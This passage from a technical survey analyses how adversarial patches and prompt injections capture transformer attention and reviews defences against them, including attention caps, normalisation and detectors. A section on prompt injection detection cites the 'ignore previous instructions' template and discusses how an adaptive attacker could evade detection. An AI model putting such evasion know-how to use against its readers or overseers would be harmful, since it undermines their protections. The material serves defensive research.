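*Robustness Tokens* (2025) provides weaker evidence that ordinary attacks use this mechanism. Adversarial images changed the size of the massive activations in large DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, and had a smaller effect in DeiT-III. The comparison did not test whether preventing this change would restore the correct output, so the change could be a by-product of the attack.

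### Capture under a causal mask

Most language models use a causal mask, which allows each query to attend only to its own token and earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues think the sink is usually the first token because every later query can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attacker who controls only later text cannot alter its key or value, and can only add tokens that compete with it for attention.

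Under a causal mask, a token in position 901 of a 1,000-token prompt can receive attention only from the last 100 queries. Even if all 100 gave it their full attention, the mean of its column in the attention matrix would be only 10%. A token's key share should therefore be averaged only over the queries that can attend to it, as Gu, Pang and colleagues do. The mask gives a defender limited protection, because the queries that produce the model's answer come last and can attend to everything before them.

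### Detecting prompt injection from attention

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model is only supposed to process, such as an email or a web page. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that successful injections draw attention away from the user's original instruction. They take the last token of the prompt, whose query most directly shapes the start of the answer, and add up its attention to all the tokens of the original instruction.

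The effect appears in only a few heads. To find them, Hung and colleagues compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences followed by a simple injected command. They measured each head's average attention to the instruction in both sets. They kept a head if its average on the harmless sentences minus four standard deviations was above its average on the injected ones plus four standard deviations. The detector averages the attention to the instruction over these heads and flags the prompt if that average is below a threshold.

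The table gives the range of AUROC scores across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. The two trained detectors are separate models, each with one score per dataset.

| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection dataset | deepset dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
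| Prompt-Guard (trained) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI detector (trained) | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Checking that the model can still repeat a secret key | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

For Llama-3-8B on the deepset data, the selected heads, roughly three of 1,024 (about 0.3%), gave an AUROC of 0.986. Using every head lowered it to 0.821. Attention sinks probably contribute to this difference, since most heads give much of their attention to the first token whether or not the prompt contains an attack.

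The Open-Prompt-Injection attacks follow fixed templates, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. High scores on them do not show how well the detector would work against an adaptive attack also designed to keep attention on the original instruction. The method also needs access to the model's attention weights, which providers of closed models rarely offer. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the detector on AI agents and examines whether the same threshold works across settings. It proposes replacing the threshold with a trained linear classifier, which would remove an advantage of the original detector, since that needs no training on examples of real attacks.

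Attention lost from the instruction may spread over a whole injected sentence, so the loss doesn't establish that one key has captured it. The detector also measures attention from just one query in a few heads. Researchers have also found that adversarial suffixes, strings added to a request to make a language model comply, draw unusual amounts of attention.

### Inducing sinks in a model's own answer

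Sinks can also form in the text that a vision-language model generates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, observed that when such models describe an image, a comma or minor word sometimes becomes a sink, and the sentences after it are less faithful to the image. They believe these tokens gather a partial and misleading summary of the input, which later tokens use instead of the image. This resembles the view of sinks as storage. *BOS Summary* (2026) likewise cites recent evidence that sinks in vision-language models hold global information that affects the output.

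Their attack adds faint noise to the whole image so that later words in the answer attend strongly to one earlier word. The captured attention therefore goes to a token that the model itself produced, not to any part of the image. GPT-4 judged how many sentences in each description contained errors. The table gives the highest rate over three noise strengths, the largest being 8/255:

| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Attack |
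|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

The attack added 5 to 6 percentage points to rates that were already above 50%. On MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, random noise accounted for most of the increase. Images made to attack LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's rate by 10.9 points, twice as much as images made for Shikra itself. If the attack worked through a model's own sinks, it should do best on the model it was built for, so the score may be noisy or the harm may arise in another way.

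The OPERA defence steers the model away from answers with sink-like attention by penalising them. It lowered MiniGPT-4's error rate on clean images to 43.7%, but the attack raised it again to as much as 60.8%. Stopping the answer before a sink appeared also reduced errors, but it made answers 45% shorter and much less useful.

### From images to text

The geometric condition for capture is, if anything, easier to meet in language models, where the first token's key aligns with the queries' common direction in nearly every head. But an attacker has far less control over a token's key in text than in images. A 16×16 patch with 256 levels per colour value allows about 10^1,850 inputs for one token, whereas Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A longer text gives the attacker more choices, and later layers combine its tokens into new keys, but the attacker can't adjust any single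 token as finely as the image patch, which is so effective because of that fine control.

Meaning also plays a larger part. An injected sentence may receive attention because it reads like a relevant instruction, which the model learned to attend to. The shift in attention that Hung and colleagues measured is compatible with this explanation, which does not require an unusual key. Blocking that attention would help show whether the shift causes the model to follow the injected instruction, as Ben-Tov and colleagues showed for adversarial suffixes.

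In models that read both images and text, the attacker again has pixels to control. These models usually place the image before the question, so the causal mask lets every word of the question and answer attend to a patch. The closest parallels to the vision results are therefore attacks on robots and shopping agents, in which patches and altered pictures draw attention from the words that guide the model's next action.

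## Defences that cap or spread attention weights

A key captures a query's attention when its attention logit exceeds those of the other keys by a large enough margin. With 197 tokens, a margin of 7.5 gives the key 90% of the query's attention. A defender can change the attention formula so that such a margin produces less weight, or so that no key can reach it. Other defences keep the formula and train the model to spread its attention. The value of each defence depends on how much weight one key, or all the keys under a patch together, can still receive.

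### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Gu and colleagues proposed the simplest change, smoothed attention. It divides every logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ/T)

A key now needs a lead T times as large to get the same weight. At T = 2, getting 90% of a query's attention takes a lead of about 15 instead of 7.5. A patch that held 90% before smoothing falls to 18% at T = 2 and 3% at T = 4. But smoothing does not cap the weight, so an attacker who can raise the logit further can regain it. Smoothing also weakens legitimate matches. A square that held half of a query's attention falls to less than 7% at T = 2.

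Gu and colleagues state without proof that smoothing brings a token's vector under attack closer to its clean vector, which is not true in general. Their inequality compares the smoothed model on the attacked image with the unsmoothed model on the clean image. If a patch leaves the attention weights unchanged, their formula gives no deviation for the unsmoothed model but some for the smoothed model, because smoothing itself changes the weights. The formula also uses the same token vectors for both images, so it ignores any change in the patch's content. The inequality is plausible when a patch has captured nearly all of a query's attention.

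In experiments, smoothing made DeiT and LeViT harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely reduced clean accuracy. It barely helped Swin, whose local windows already restrict a patch. The attack maximised only the cross-entropy, so the experiments do not show how well smoothing would work against an objective that rewards large logits. If a defender trains the model with the temperature T in place, training can also cancel its effect by making the queries T times as long.

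### Max Attention Suppression

Yuan and colleagues wanted a firm ceiling. Their defence in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Max Attention Suppression, squashes each logit A before softmax:

A′ = ½ · (A/(1 + |A|) + 1) · L, where L = ln((N − 1)T/(1 − T))

Here N is the number of tokens, and T is now the highest weight that the defender will allow. The fraction A/(1 + |A|) lies between −1 and 1 for any logit A, so A′ lies between 0 and L. L is the amount by which a key's logit must exceed the others, when those are all equal, for the key to receive a weight of T.

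The proof takes the attacker's best case. A key's weight rises with its own logit and falls as its rivals' logits rise, so it is greatest when the key is at L and every rival is at 0. The weight is then

exp(L) / (exp(L) + N − 1) = [T/(1 − T)] / [T/(1 − T) + 1] = T

so no weight can exceed T.

In practice the limit is usually much lower. A 512×512 image cut into 16-pixel squares has 1,024 tokens, and with T = 0.3 this gives L = 6.1. If the other keys' raw logits are zero, squashing moves them to L/2, and the attacker's lead cannot exceed 3.0. One key can then receive at most 2% of the attention. The limit rises to 24% if the other keys' raw logits are −9. Unlike ordinary softmax, the squashing function is affected by adding a constant to a whole row of logits, so the protection depends on the values the other keys' logits take after training.

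With a threshold of T = 0.3, the segmentation model SegFormer's accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 48.25 to 48.10 mIoU. The threshold also reduced the model's agreement with the attacker's labels under a 150-pixel patch, from 49.3% to 34.1% for a patch optimised for the Permute target and from 40.0% to 23.4% for the Strip target. Yuan and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 and found 0.3 the best. They suggest that a lower threshold leaves the model too little room to distinguish between tokens.

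### Random attention dropout

The second part of their defence, random attention dropout, sets each attention weight to zero with probability 0.5. Dropout is a common training technique, but here it stays on when the model is in use, so that some queries do not attend to the patch at all.

Dropout helps little against a large patch. If the patch covers 88 tokens, a query typically loses about 44 of them, give or take five, and the chance of losing all 88 is negligible. The query also loses about half of its other tokens, so the patch's share of what remains hardly changes. Dropout alone lowered SegFormer's agreement with the Permute labels only from 49.3% to 46.8%. Adding dropout to Max Attention Suppression lowered the figure from 34.1% to 33.7%, so the cap provides nearly all of the combination's benefit.

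Yuan and colleagues compared the combination against a fixed temperature on five other models. The table gives agreement with the Permute labels, with the change in clean mIoU in brackets. Lower agreement is better for the defender.

| Model | No defence | Temperature | Cap and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 40.4% | 32.0% (−0.1) | 14.6% (0.0) |
| Segmenter, ViT | 70.4% | 57.0% (−4.8) | 53.8% (−0.6) |
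| UPerNet, DeiT | 79.2% | 75.1% (−1.2) | 51.7% (−0.7) |
| SeMask, Swin | 30.6% | 22.5% (−3.5) | 18.3% (−0.7) |
| UPerNet, Swin | 22.8% | 18.0% (−0.2) | 14.3% (−0.8) |

The cap beats the temperature on every model, though only narrowly on Segmenter. The defence reduces agreement with the attacker's chosen labels more than it restores the correct ones. On SegFormer, 82% of pixels were correct without an attack. Under attack, 7.6% of the pixels outside the patch were correct without the defence and 13.9% with it. On Nonlocal, the defence raised this figure from 9.1% to 25.6%.

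### One cap, many tokens

Max Attention Suppression limits each key separately, and a patch that covers m tokens has m keys. If all of them are at L and all the others at 0, their combined weight is

m(N − 1)T / [m(N − 1)T + (N − m)(1 − T)] ≈ mT / (mT + 1 − T)

where the approximation holds when the patch covers a small part of the image. With T = 0.3, one token can take 0.3 of a query's attention, four can take 0.63, and the roughly 90 tokens under a 150×150 patch can take about 0.98. For a patch of that size, the formal guarantee is almost worthless.

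The next table gives this limit for several patch sizes, and the lower limit that applies when the ordinary keys have raw logits of zero. Both limits assume 1,024 tokens of 16×16 pixels. SegFormer uses other grids, so only the trend is comparable with its measured scores. Those scores are again agreement with the Permute labels.

| Patch width | Tokens covered | Limit, rivals at the minimum | Limit, rivals at zero | SegFormer, no defence | SegFormer, cap and dropout |
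|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 39 | 95% | 45% | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| 125 pixels | 61 | 97% | 57% | 41.0% | 24.3% |
| 150 pixels | 88 | 98% | 66% | 49.3% | 33.7% |
| 175 pixels | 120 | 98% | 74% | 55.6% | 42.7% |

The defence removes 57% of the attacker's score for the smallest patch but only 23% for the largest, as expected if the contributions of the keys under the patch add up.

Even a single token can build up influence over several layers. Suppose that in each layer every other token gives 30% of its attention to the patch token, which keeps its own content. Suppose also that the residual connection and the attention output count equally, as in attention rollout. After 12 layers, the patch accounts for 1 − 0.85¹², or 86%, of every other token's content. This estimate is crude, but it shows that a moderate limit on attention per layer can still allow a large total influence.

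Capping a patch's attention weight does not limit the length of its value vector, so a patch with a long value vector can still dominate a head's output. Gated attention can scale down the head's whole output, whatever its attention weights are.

### How hard the attackers tried

Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, two of which they designed for their own defence. Both start from DAG, the standard attack in their experiments. MaxVarDAG also rewards a high variance among the attention weights, and MaxAttnDAG rewards attention to the tokens under the patch. These are the Permute scores for five of the ten attacks, before and after adding the combined defence:

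| Attack | SegFormer, no defence | SegFormer, defended | UPerNet-DeiT, no defence | UPerNet-DeiT, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 49.3% | 33.7% | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| MaxVarDAG | 45.3% | 30.8% | 67.8% | 37.1% |
| MaxAttnDAG | 47.3% | 31.2% | 69.2% | 39.1% |
| Attention-Fool | 55.2% | 34.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| AutoAttack | 58.4% | 39.1% | 84.5% | 60.4% |

The two adaptive attacks are weaker than DAG in every column. Setting the extra term's weight to zero turns either attack back into DAG, so a well-tuned version should do at least as well. The extra terms evidently hurt these attacks, much as Patch-Fool's attention term did when Fu and colleagues left its conflicts with the cross-entropy loss unresolved. The strongest attack in the table is AutoAttack, a general-purpose combination of four methods with no attention term.

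Both adaptive terms use the attention weights after softmax, where gradients are often tiny. The squashing function shrinks the gradient further, in proportion to 1/(1 + |A|)². At a raw logit of 9, the gradient is a hundredth of its size at 0. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from obstructing the attacker's gradient rather than from the cap. Yuan and colleagues' formula for Attention-Fool also omits the normalisation of queries and keys, although Lovisotto and colleagues found that their attention losses performed clearly worse than the cross-entropy loss without it.

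A more demanding attack would raise the logits of all keys under the patch together, before squashing, and tune the balance with the segmentation loss. Until someone runs such an attack, the measured scores are an optimistic estimate of how well the defence resists attack.

### Query-key normalisation

Another way to limit the lead is to give every query and every key a length of 1. Their dot product is then the cosine of the angle between them, which the model multiplies by a scale s. All logits lie between −s and s, so no key can lead another by more than 2s, and its weight cannot exceed

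1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−2s))

The lead reaches this limit only when the attacker's key points exactly along the query and all the other keys point the opposite way. If the other keys are perpendicular to the query, the lead is only s. The table shows both cases for one key.

| Scale s | Others opposite, n = 197 | Others perpendicular, n = 197 | Others opposite, n = 577 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
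| 2 | 22% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 9.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 43% | 97% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The bound gives useful protection only up to a scale of about 2. At that scale, no legitimate key can receive more than 22% of the attention weight either, so the model can hardly focus on anything. The bound is useless at a scale of 8, which standard attention would have with d = 64 if every query and key had length 8.

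Designers introduced query-key normalisation to stabilise training, not to stop attackers, and they usually let the model learn its scale. Govindarajan and colleagues compare a version that learns one scale per head with another that learns scales for each dimension. In the second, s becomes the largest product of a query scale and the matching key scale. Unless the designer limits the learned scales, training can raise them until the bound no longer limits attention weights.

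Their own method, QUEST, normalises the keys but not the queries. The logit is then ‖qᵢ‖·cos θᵢⱼ, so the length of each query acts as its scale. A key can no longer draw attention by being long, but it can still do so by pointing along the mean query. In the artificial head of Lovisotto and colleagues, with μ = 1 and d = 64, a key pointing exactly that way would have an average logit of 8, while ordinary keys would average about −5.7. Its lead is about 13 even after allowing for the spread among the ordinary keys, and a lead of 9.9 is enough to take 99% of a query's attention.

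Normalisation may even help the attacker, since the model then does part of what Lovisotto and colleagues had to build into their loss.

Govindarajan and colleagues measured accuracy under faint changes to whole images, using a ViT-Tiny trained with the DeiT recipe. Their table includes Elliptical attention, which compares queries and keys by a weighted distance. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

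| Attention | No attack | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.5% | 43.7% | 47.2% | 26.6% |
| QUEST | 73.3% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 27.3% |
| Elliptical | 71.5% | 46.3% | 58.0% | 27.4% |
| Both combined | 72.5% | 47.3% | 59.2% | 28.5% |

Combining the two improves accuracy by 12 points under SPSA but by only 2 under AutoAttack, the strongest of the attacks, so much of the apparent robustness disappears when the attack improves. These results are weak evidence about patches, because a patch may change its pixels by any amount and can therefore turn a key by the large angle that capture requires. Normalising both queries and keys also lowered accuracy on clean images. In a separate comparison, the version with scales for each dimension reached 71.6%, while standard attention reached 72.6%.

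### Distance-based attention

A key can also score by being close to the query instead of by having a large dot product with it. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, write the logit as minus half the squared distance between the two vectors. With the usual scaling by √d, it expands to

sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/(2√d) = (qᵢ·kⱼ − ½‖kⱼ‖² − ½‖qᵢ‖²)/√d

The last term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it, leaving the ordinary dot product minus a penalty for the key's length. An attacker can therefore no longer gain by lengthening a key without limit. The key with the highest average logit is the mean query, and moving the key beyond that point lowers the average.

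How much this key gains depends on where the ordinary keys are. Its average lead over them is

(V + ‖q̄ − k̄‖²) / (2√d)

where q̄ and k̄ are the centres of the queries and keys, and V is the mean squared distance of the ordinary keys from their centre. In the artificial head with μ = 1 and d = 64, V is 64 and the centres are 16 apart, so the lead is 20, more than enough for capture. With dot products, the distance between the two clusters did not matter in itself. Here it does, and a model whose keys lie far from its queries is easy to capture.

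The protection is much better if the model uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The two centres then coincide, and the lead in this example falls to 4. Each query also lies at distance zero from its own token's key, so no other key can score higher. A single foreign key can therefore receive at most half of a query's attention, and m foreign keys together can receive at most m/(m + 1), which is 80% for four keys and 99% for 88. Sander and colleagues cite evidence from Kim and colleagues that transformers perform about as well with a shared matrix.

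No published experiment appears to test distance-based attention against an adversarial patch. The results for Elliptical attention come closest, but they concern faint noise.

### Fixing the total that each key receives

Sander and colleagues replaced softmax, which normalises only the rows of the attention matrix, with Sinkhorn's algorithm. The algorithm alternately normalises the rows and columns until each row and each column sums to 1, producing a doubly stochastic matrix. Three to five steps are usually enough, and the extra computation is small.

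In the invented four-token example near the start, the attacker's key held 3.55 of the 4 units of attention. Normalising the columns and then the rows once more gives this table:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Query 2 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Query 3 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Query 4 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Column sum | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

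The attacker's key has lost its advantage, and the differences among the other keys have become visible again.

Sander and colleagues prove that adding a constant to any column of logits does not change the final matrix. The mean query adds such a constant, q̄·kⱼ/√d, to column j, so aligning a key with the mean query does not help the attacker if the algorithm runs to convergence. Each key's share of the total attention is fixed at 1/n. A patch that covers 88 of 1,024 tokens therefore gets 8.6%, which equals its share of the image and is far below the 98% that Max Attention Suppression allows.

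Doubly stochastic attention limits the average attention a key receives over all queries, so a key can still take all of one query's attention if the others give it none. This matters for a ViT classifier, which uses only the class token to make its prediction. An attacker could target the part of the class token's query that differs from the mean. In the first layer that query is the same for every image, so the attacker could compute it in advance. A doubly stochastic model might therefore resist capture in the full sense and still misclassify the image. Detectors and segmentation models should benefit more from the limit because they depend on many queries.

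The constraint also rules out attention sinks, which many models use, because a sink needs a column sum well above 1. Every square of plain background must receive as much attention as the object in the picture. Sander and colleagues nevertheless report accuracy gains over ordinary transformers on 3D shapes, text and images, and *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) lists several later studies with similar gains. None of this work appears to include a test against patches, even though column sums are directly linked to capture.

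### Training the model to spread its attention

Sander and colleagues also found that most column sums in three ordinary transformers moved towards 1 during training. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, describe the opposite tendency in several image models. In the middle and deep layers, nearly all queries attended to the same few tokens, a pattern they call token overfocusing. Adding random noise to an image could completely change which tokens these were.

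Their attention diversification loss penalises this pattern during training. It first sets to zero every attention weight below 2/n, or twice the even share. It then takes the cosine between each query's remaining weights âᵢ and their average ā over all queries:

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ (âᵢ·ā) / (‖âᵢ‖·‖ā‖)

If one key captures every query, all the rows are identical and the loss reaches its maximum of 1. If each of 196 tokens attends only to itself, the loss is 1/√196, or about 0.07. The loss therefore favours local attention, and the trained models did develop heads in which tokens attended mainly to themselves and their neighbours.

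Guo and colleagues also introduced token-aware pooling, which averages each token with its neighbours before attention. A small predictor chooses how far apart the averaged tokens lie, and can also leave the token unchanged. Together, the loss and the pooling raised DeiT-B's accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 82.4% and lowered its error score on corrupted ones from 48.5 to 46.6. On FAN, a model designed for robustness, the error score fell from 46.1 to 43.7. Used alone, the loss gave an improvement of 1.7 points and the pooling 1.2.

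The corruptions were noise, blur, weather and similar effects, none of which an attacker had optimised. The loss shapes the attention weights during training but doesn't limit them afterwards, so a patch optimised against the finished model may still make every row alike. Pooling has a more direct effect, similar to that of misaligning a patch. If the model averages a 3×3 block of tokens, a single attacked token supplies only a ninth of any resulting key. But the attacked token's content probably influences the predictor, and an attacker might use this to make the predictor leave that token unpooled.

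### Is broader attention safer?

*PatchGuard*, the 2025 paper on detecting anomalies in images, gives a theoretical argument that broader attention makes a model harder to attack. The argument bounds the input change an attacker needs to produce a given change in the output. This bound grows with λ, the largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse of the attention matrix, which reverses the mixing of tokens as far as possible. When every token attends only to itself, λ is 1. According to the paper, λ should be larger when attention is broader, so the attacker would need a larger change.

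The conclusion does not follow, because the bound is an upper limit on the change the attacker needs, and a smaller change may also work. Perfectly even attention is also a problem for the argument. Its matrix is its own pseudo-inverse, so λ is 1, the same as when each token attends only to itself.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They add a term to the training loss that rewards weights below the even share for rising towards it, in the last layer only. All the models also trained on attacked images. The table gives AUROC for detecting anomalous images, without an attack and under changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value:

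| Dataset | Without the term: clean / attacked | With the term: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 89.3% / 60.7% | 88.1% / 71.1% |
| VisA | 90.1% / 62.9% | 88.5% / 74.3% |
| BTAD | 88.6% / 74.3% | 85.3% / 82.1% |
| BraTS2021 | 95.2% / 72.0% | 94.3% / 81.0% |

The term improves robustness by 8 to 11 points and lowers the score on clean images by 1 to 3 points. Making it five times as strong reduced both scores on every dataset. These tests did not include adversarial patches, despite the method's name.

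An attacker can also do damage by spreading attention evenly. The dispersion attack in *Corrupting Attention* did this with optimised faint noise and ruined DETR's detection. This is compatible with the anomaly detector's result, because that model learned its task while the extra term broadened its attention, whereas DETR had learned to rely on specific connections that the noise then removed. A model can work with broad attention if it has trained with it. Both concentrated and even attention can do damage when an attacker imposes a pattern that the model has not learned to use.

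## Defences that find, discount or remove the attacker's token

A cap on attention weights leaves the attacker's token in the calculation, where it can add some of its content in every layer. Other defences treat that token as an outlier and discount it, alter it or leave it out. Most of them depend on the captured key or its content looking unusual, which an attacker can try to avoid. Certified defences don't depend on this, but they must run the model many times for each image.

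### Attention as an average that resists outliers

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, so one extreme value can badly distort the output. Statistics has many robust alternatives to the average, such as the median. *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) applies this idea to vision transformers, replacing the weighted average with an aggregation that detects and masks outlying tokens.

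Han, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, developed several versions from one reading of attention. They treat each key and its value as an observation, and the head's output as an estimate of the value that belongs at the query's position. Keys near the query count for more:

oᵢ = Σⱼ K(qᵢ − kⱼ)·vⱼ / Σⱼ K(qᵢ − kⱼ), where K(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/(2√d))

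This is distance-based attention, which matches ordinary softmax attention when all the keys have the same length. The sum in the denominator estimates how densely the keys lie around the query. Every key has an equal say in that estimate, so Han and colleagues add weights that shrink for outliers:

oᵢ = Σⱼ ωⱼ·K(qᵢ − kⱼ)·vⱼ / Σⱼ ω′ⱼ·K(qᵢ − kⱼ)

The weight ω′ⱼ depends on how far key j lies from the bulk of the keys. The weight ωⱼ also depends on the value, so an unusual value can reduce a token's influence even if its key is ordinary.

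How much weight the attacker's key loses depends on the rule for setting the weights. Suppose K is 0.5 between any two ordinary keys and close to 0 between the attacker's key and all the others. In the space where the method measures distance, an ordinary key then lies √0.5, or 0.71, from the average, and the attacker's key lies √1.5, or 1.22, from it. One rule, based on the Huber loss, reduces a key's weight at most in inverse proportion to this distance, so the attacker's key keeps at least 0.71/1.22, or 58%, of an ordinary key's weight. That is equivalent to lowering its logit by at most 0.55, which is little protection against an attacker who can gain a logit lead of 7.5 or more.

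Another, much stricter rule multiplies the average by a factor β slightly above 1, then finds the closest average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the same example, with 196 ordinary keys, the attacker's weight drops to exactly zero once β exceeds about 1.02. But the rule would do the same to any isolated key, including that of a lone bird in an empty sky.

The median-of-means variant needs no distances. It draws several random subsets of the keys and, for each query, computes the average of K over each subset. The query then attends only to the subset with the median average. In the classical method the subsets do not overlap, so a single captured key would push only its own subset to the top of the ranking, and the median subset would not contain it.

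Han and colleagues let the subsets overlap because separate blocks gave the model too limited a view. In their text experiments, each subset was 80% as long as the sequence. A random subset of that size has a 0.8 probability of containing any given token, or about 0.55 if the draw can repeat tokens. More than half the subsets will therefore usually contain the attacker's key, and the median one probably will too. Subsets of 10% would reliably exclude a single token, but each query could then use only a tenth of the image.

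The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for a tiny ViT and perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. The text attack replaces selected keywords with the meaningless token "AAA".

| Attention | Images, clean | Images, PGD | Text, clean | Text, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% | 41.8% | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| Huber weights | 72.8% | 44.2% | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| Projected weights (β) | 73.2% | 44.5% | 32.2 | 55.0 |
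| Median-of-means | 71.9% | 43.8% | 34.7 | 52.1 |

The gains on text are large, but the attacker did not design the replacement token's key. On images, the gains under PGD are only 2 to 3 points, and the attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255. Such a faint change may not make any key an outlier, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence handles a patch that moves one key a long way. The projected weights are also slow to compute because each head requires solving an optimisation problem, so Han and colleagues left them out of their speed comparison.

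### Finding the token by the attention it draws

A defender can leave the attention mechanism unchanged and use its weights to find and remove the patch. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, observed that patches are active in only a few layers. According to Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, these are typically the middle layers. The defence by Liu, Guo and colleagues searches those layers for tokens with suspiciously high attention scores and masks them in the input, leaving the rest of the image for the classifier. They report that it detects more than 95% of patches in attacks that cover 1–3% of the image and can otherwise reduce accuracy to 0%.

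An attacker who knows which layers the defender watches can aim at others, such as the first layer, which was the best target in ViT-B. The patch might still draw attention in the middle layers as a side effect, but the attacker could add a penalty for this attention.

ViTGuard checks for inconsistency between the classifier's processing of an image and of its reconstruction, rather than for a high score. It hides a random half of the squares and has a second network, trained only on clean images, fill them in from the other half. For patch attacks, it repeats this with the halves swapped, to replace every square once. It then runs the classifier on the original and the reconstruction, and rejects the image if the distance between the class token's attention rollouts exceeds a threshold. A second detector compares the class token's vectors in the same way.

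Sun, Nwodo and colleagues attacked ViT-Base with four token-sized patches. On Tiny-ImageNet, Attention-Fool lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 13.3%. The attention detector had an AUROC of 0.992, and the class-token detector only 0.757. Both used the second layer, where the patches may have redirected attention but not yet changed the class token much. On two other datasets, both detectors used the last layer and scored about 0.99 or higher.

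The threshold still produces false alarms, because Sun, Nwodo and colleagues set it to reject 1% or 5% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 carries a patch, a detector that catches every patch and rejects 1% of clean images raises about ten false alarms for each real attack. Rejecting an image also doesn't recover its label, so an attacker who only wants to stop a system from working may still succeed. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues report that ViTGuard withstands an adaptive attack.

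### Transforming unusual tokens

STRAP-ViT intervenes before the first attention layer, so it does not have to wait for a patch to attract attention. It works on the tokens in four steps:

1. It passes each token's vector through a softmax, which turns the vector into a set of positive numbers p that sum to 1.
2. It compares p with q, the average of the same quantity over clean images at the same position.
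3. It selects the tokens that differ most, usually two, four or eight of them.
4. It applies randomly chosen transformations to those tokens and passes all the tokens to the rest of the model.

The comparison uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here H is the entropy. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or 0.69, if they do not overlap. One of the three transformations limits the length of the token's vector, another shrinks and shifts it, and the third passes it through a softmax. The defence draws one, two or all three and applies them in random order, which makes 15 possible sequences.

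*STRAP-ViT* tests the defence on ViT-B/16 against Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch and two later attacks, LaVAN and GDPA. The defence lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images only from 80.5% to 80.1%.

| Attack | Patch width in pixels | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 40 | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Adversarial Patch | 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN | 40 | 7.4% | 79.2% |
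| LaVAN | 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA | 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% |

None of these attacks is optimised to draw attention, and all use patches at least six times the area of a token. The paper requires the transformed tokens to cover at least half the patch. Two tokens cover at most 512 pixels, less than a third of a 40×40 patch, so at least four must be transformed. Even then, the attacker still controls all or part of several other tokens. That may be harmless if the attack depends on a large pattern, but Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool can cause errors with one token.

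The transformations have a weakness too. If the defence only shortens a vector without changing its direction, as one version of the length limit does, the normalisation layer before attention undoes the shortening almost completely. The first attention layer then computes almost the same key as before, so the token can capture the same queries. The other transformations generally change the direction, but the defence draws the length limit alone one time in seven.

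Some of the reported numbers cannot be right. The results for two, three and four simultaneous patches from another attack, RP2, are identical to the GDPA results for single patches of 40, 45 and 50 pixels, and one accuracy on DINOv2 is 100.3%. In the results for five patches, which have no such duplicate, accuracy rises from 3.1% to 73.4%.

The adaptive attack keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value among the clean image's tokens and trains the patch to survive all the transformations. *STRAP-ViT* reports that this attack lowers accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. This loss is much larger than in the main tests, and a better attack might cause a larger one. Because the defence selects a fixed number of tokens, an attacker could make a few parts of the patch conspicuous enough to fill the selection and leave the rest inconspicuous. The adaptive attack does not use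 this strategy or include an objective for attention.

### Can a patch be quiet and still win?

A patch needs an unusual key to receive most of the attention, and that makes it easier to detect. In the artificial head of Lovisotto and colleagues, with μ = 1 and d = 64, the successful attack moved the token about 14 standard deviations along the mean direction. If a detector limited the move to three standard deviations, the key's average logit would rise by 3 instead of 14, and its lead over the other 196 keys would be about 2. It would then receive roughly 4% of a typical query's attention instead of 99%.

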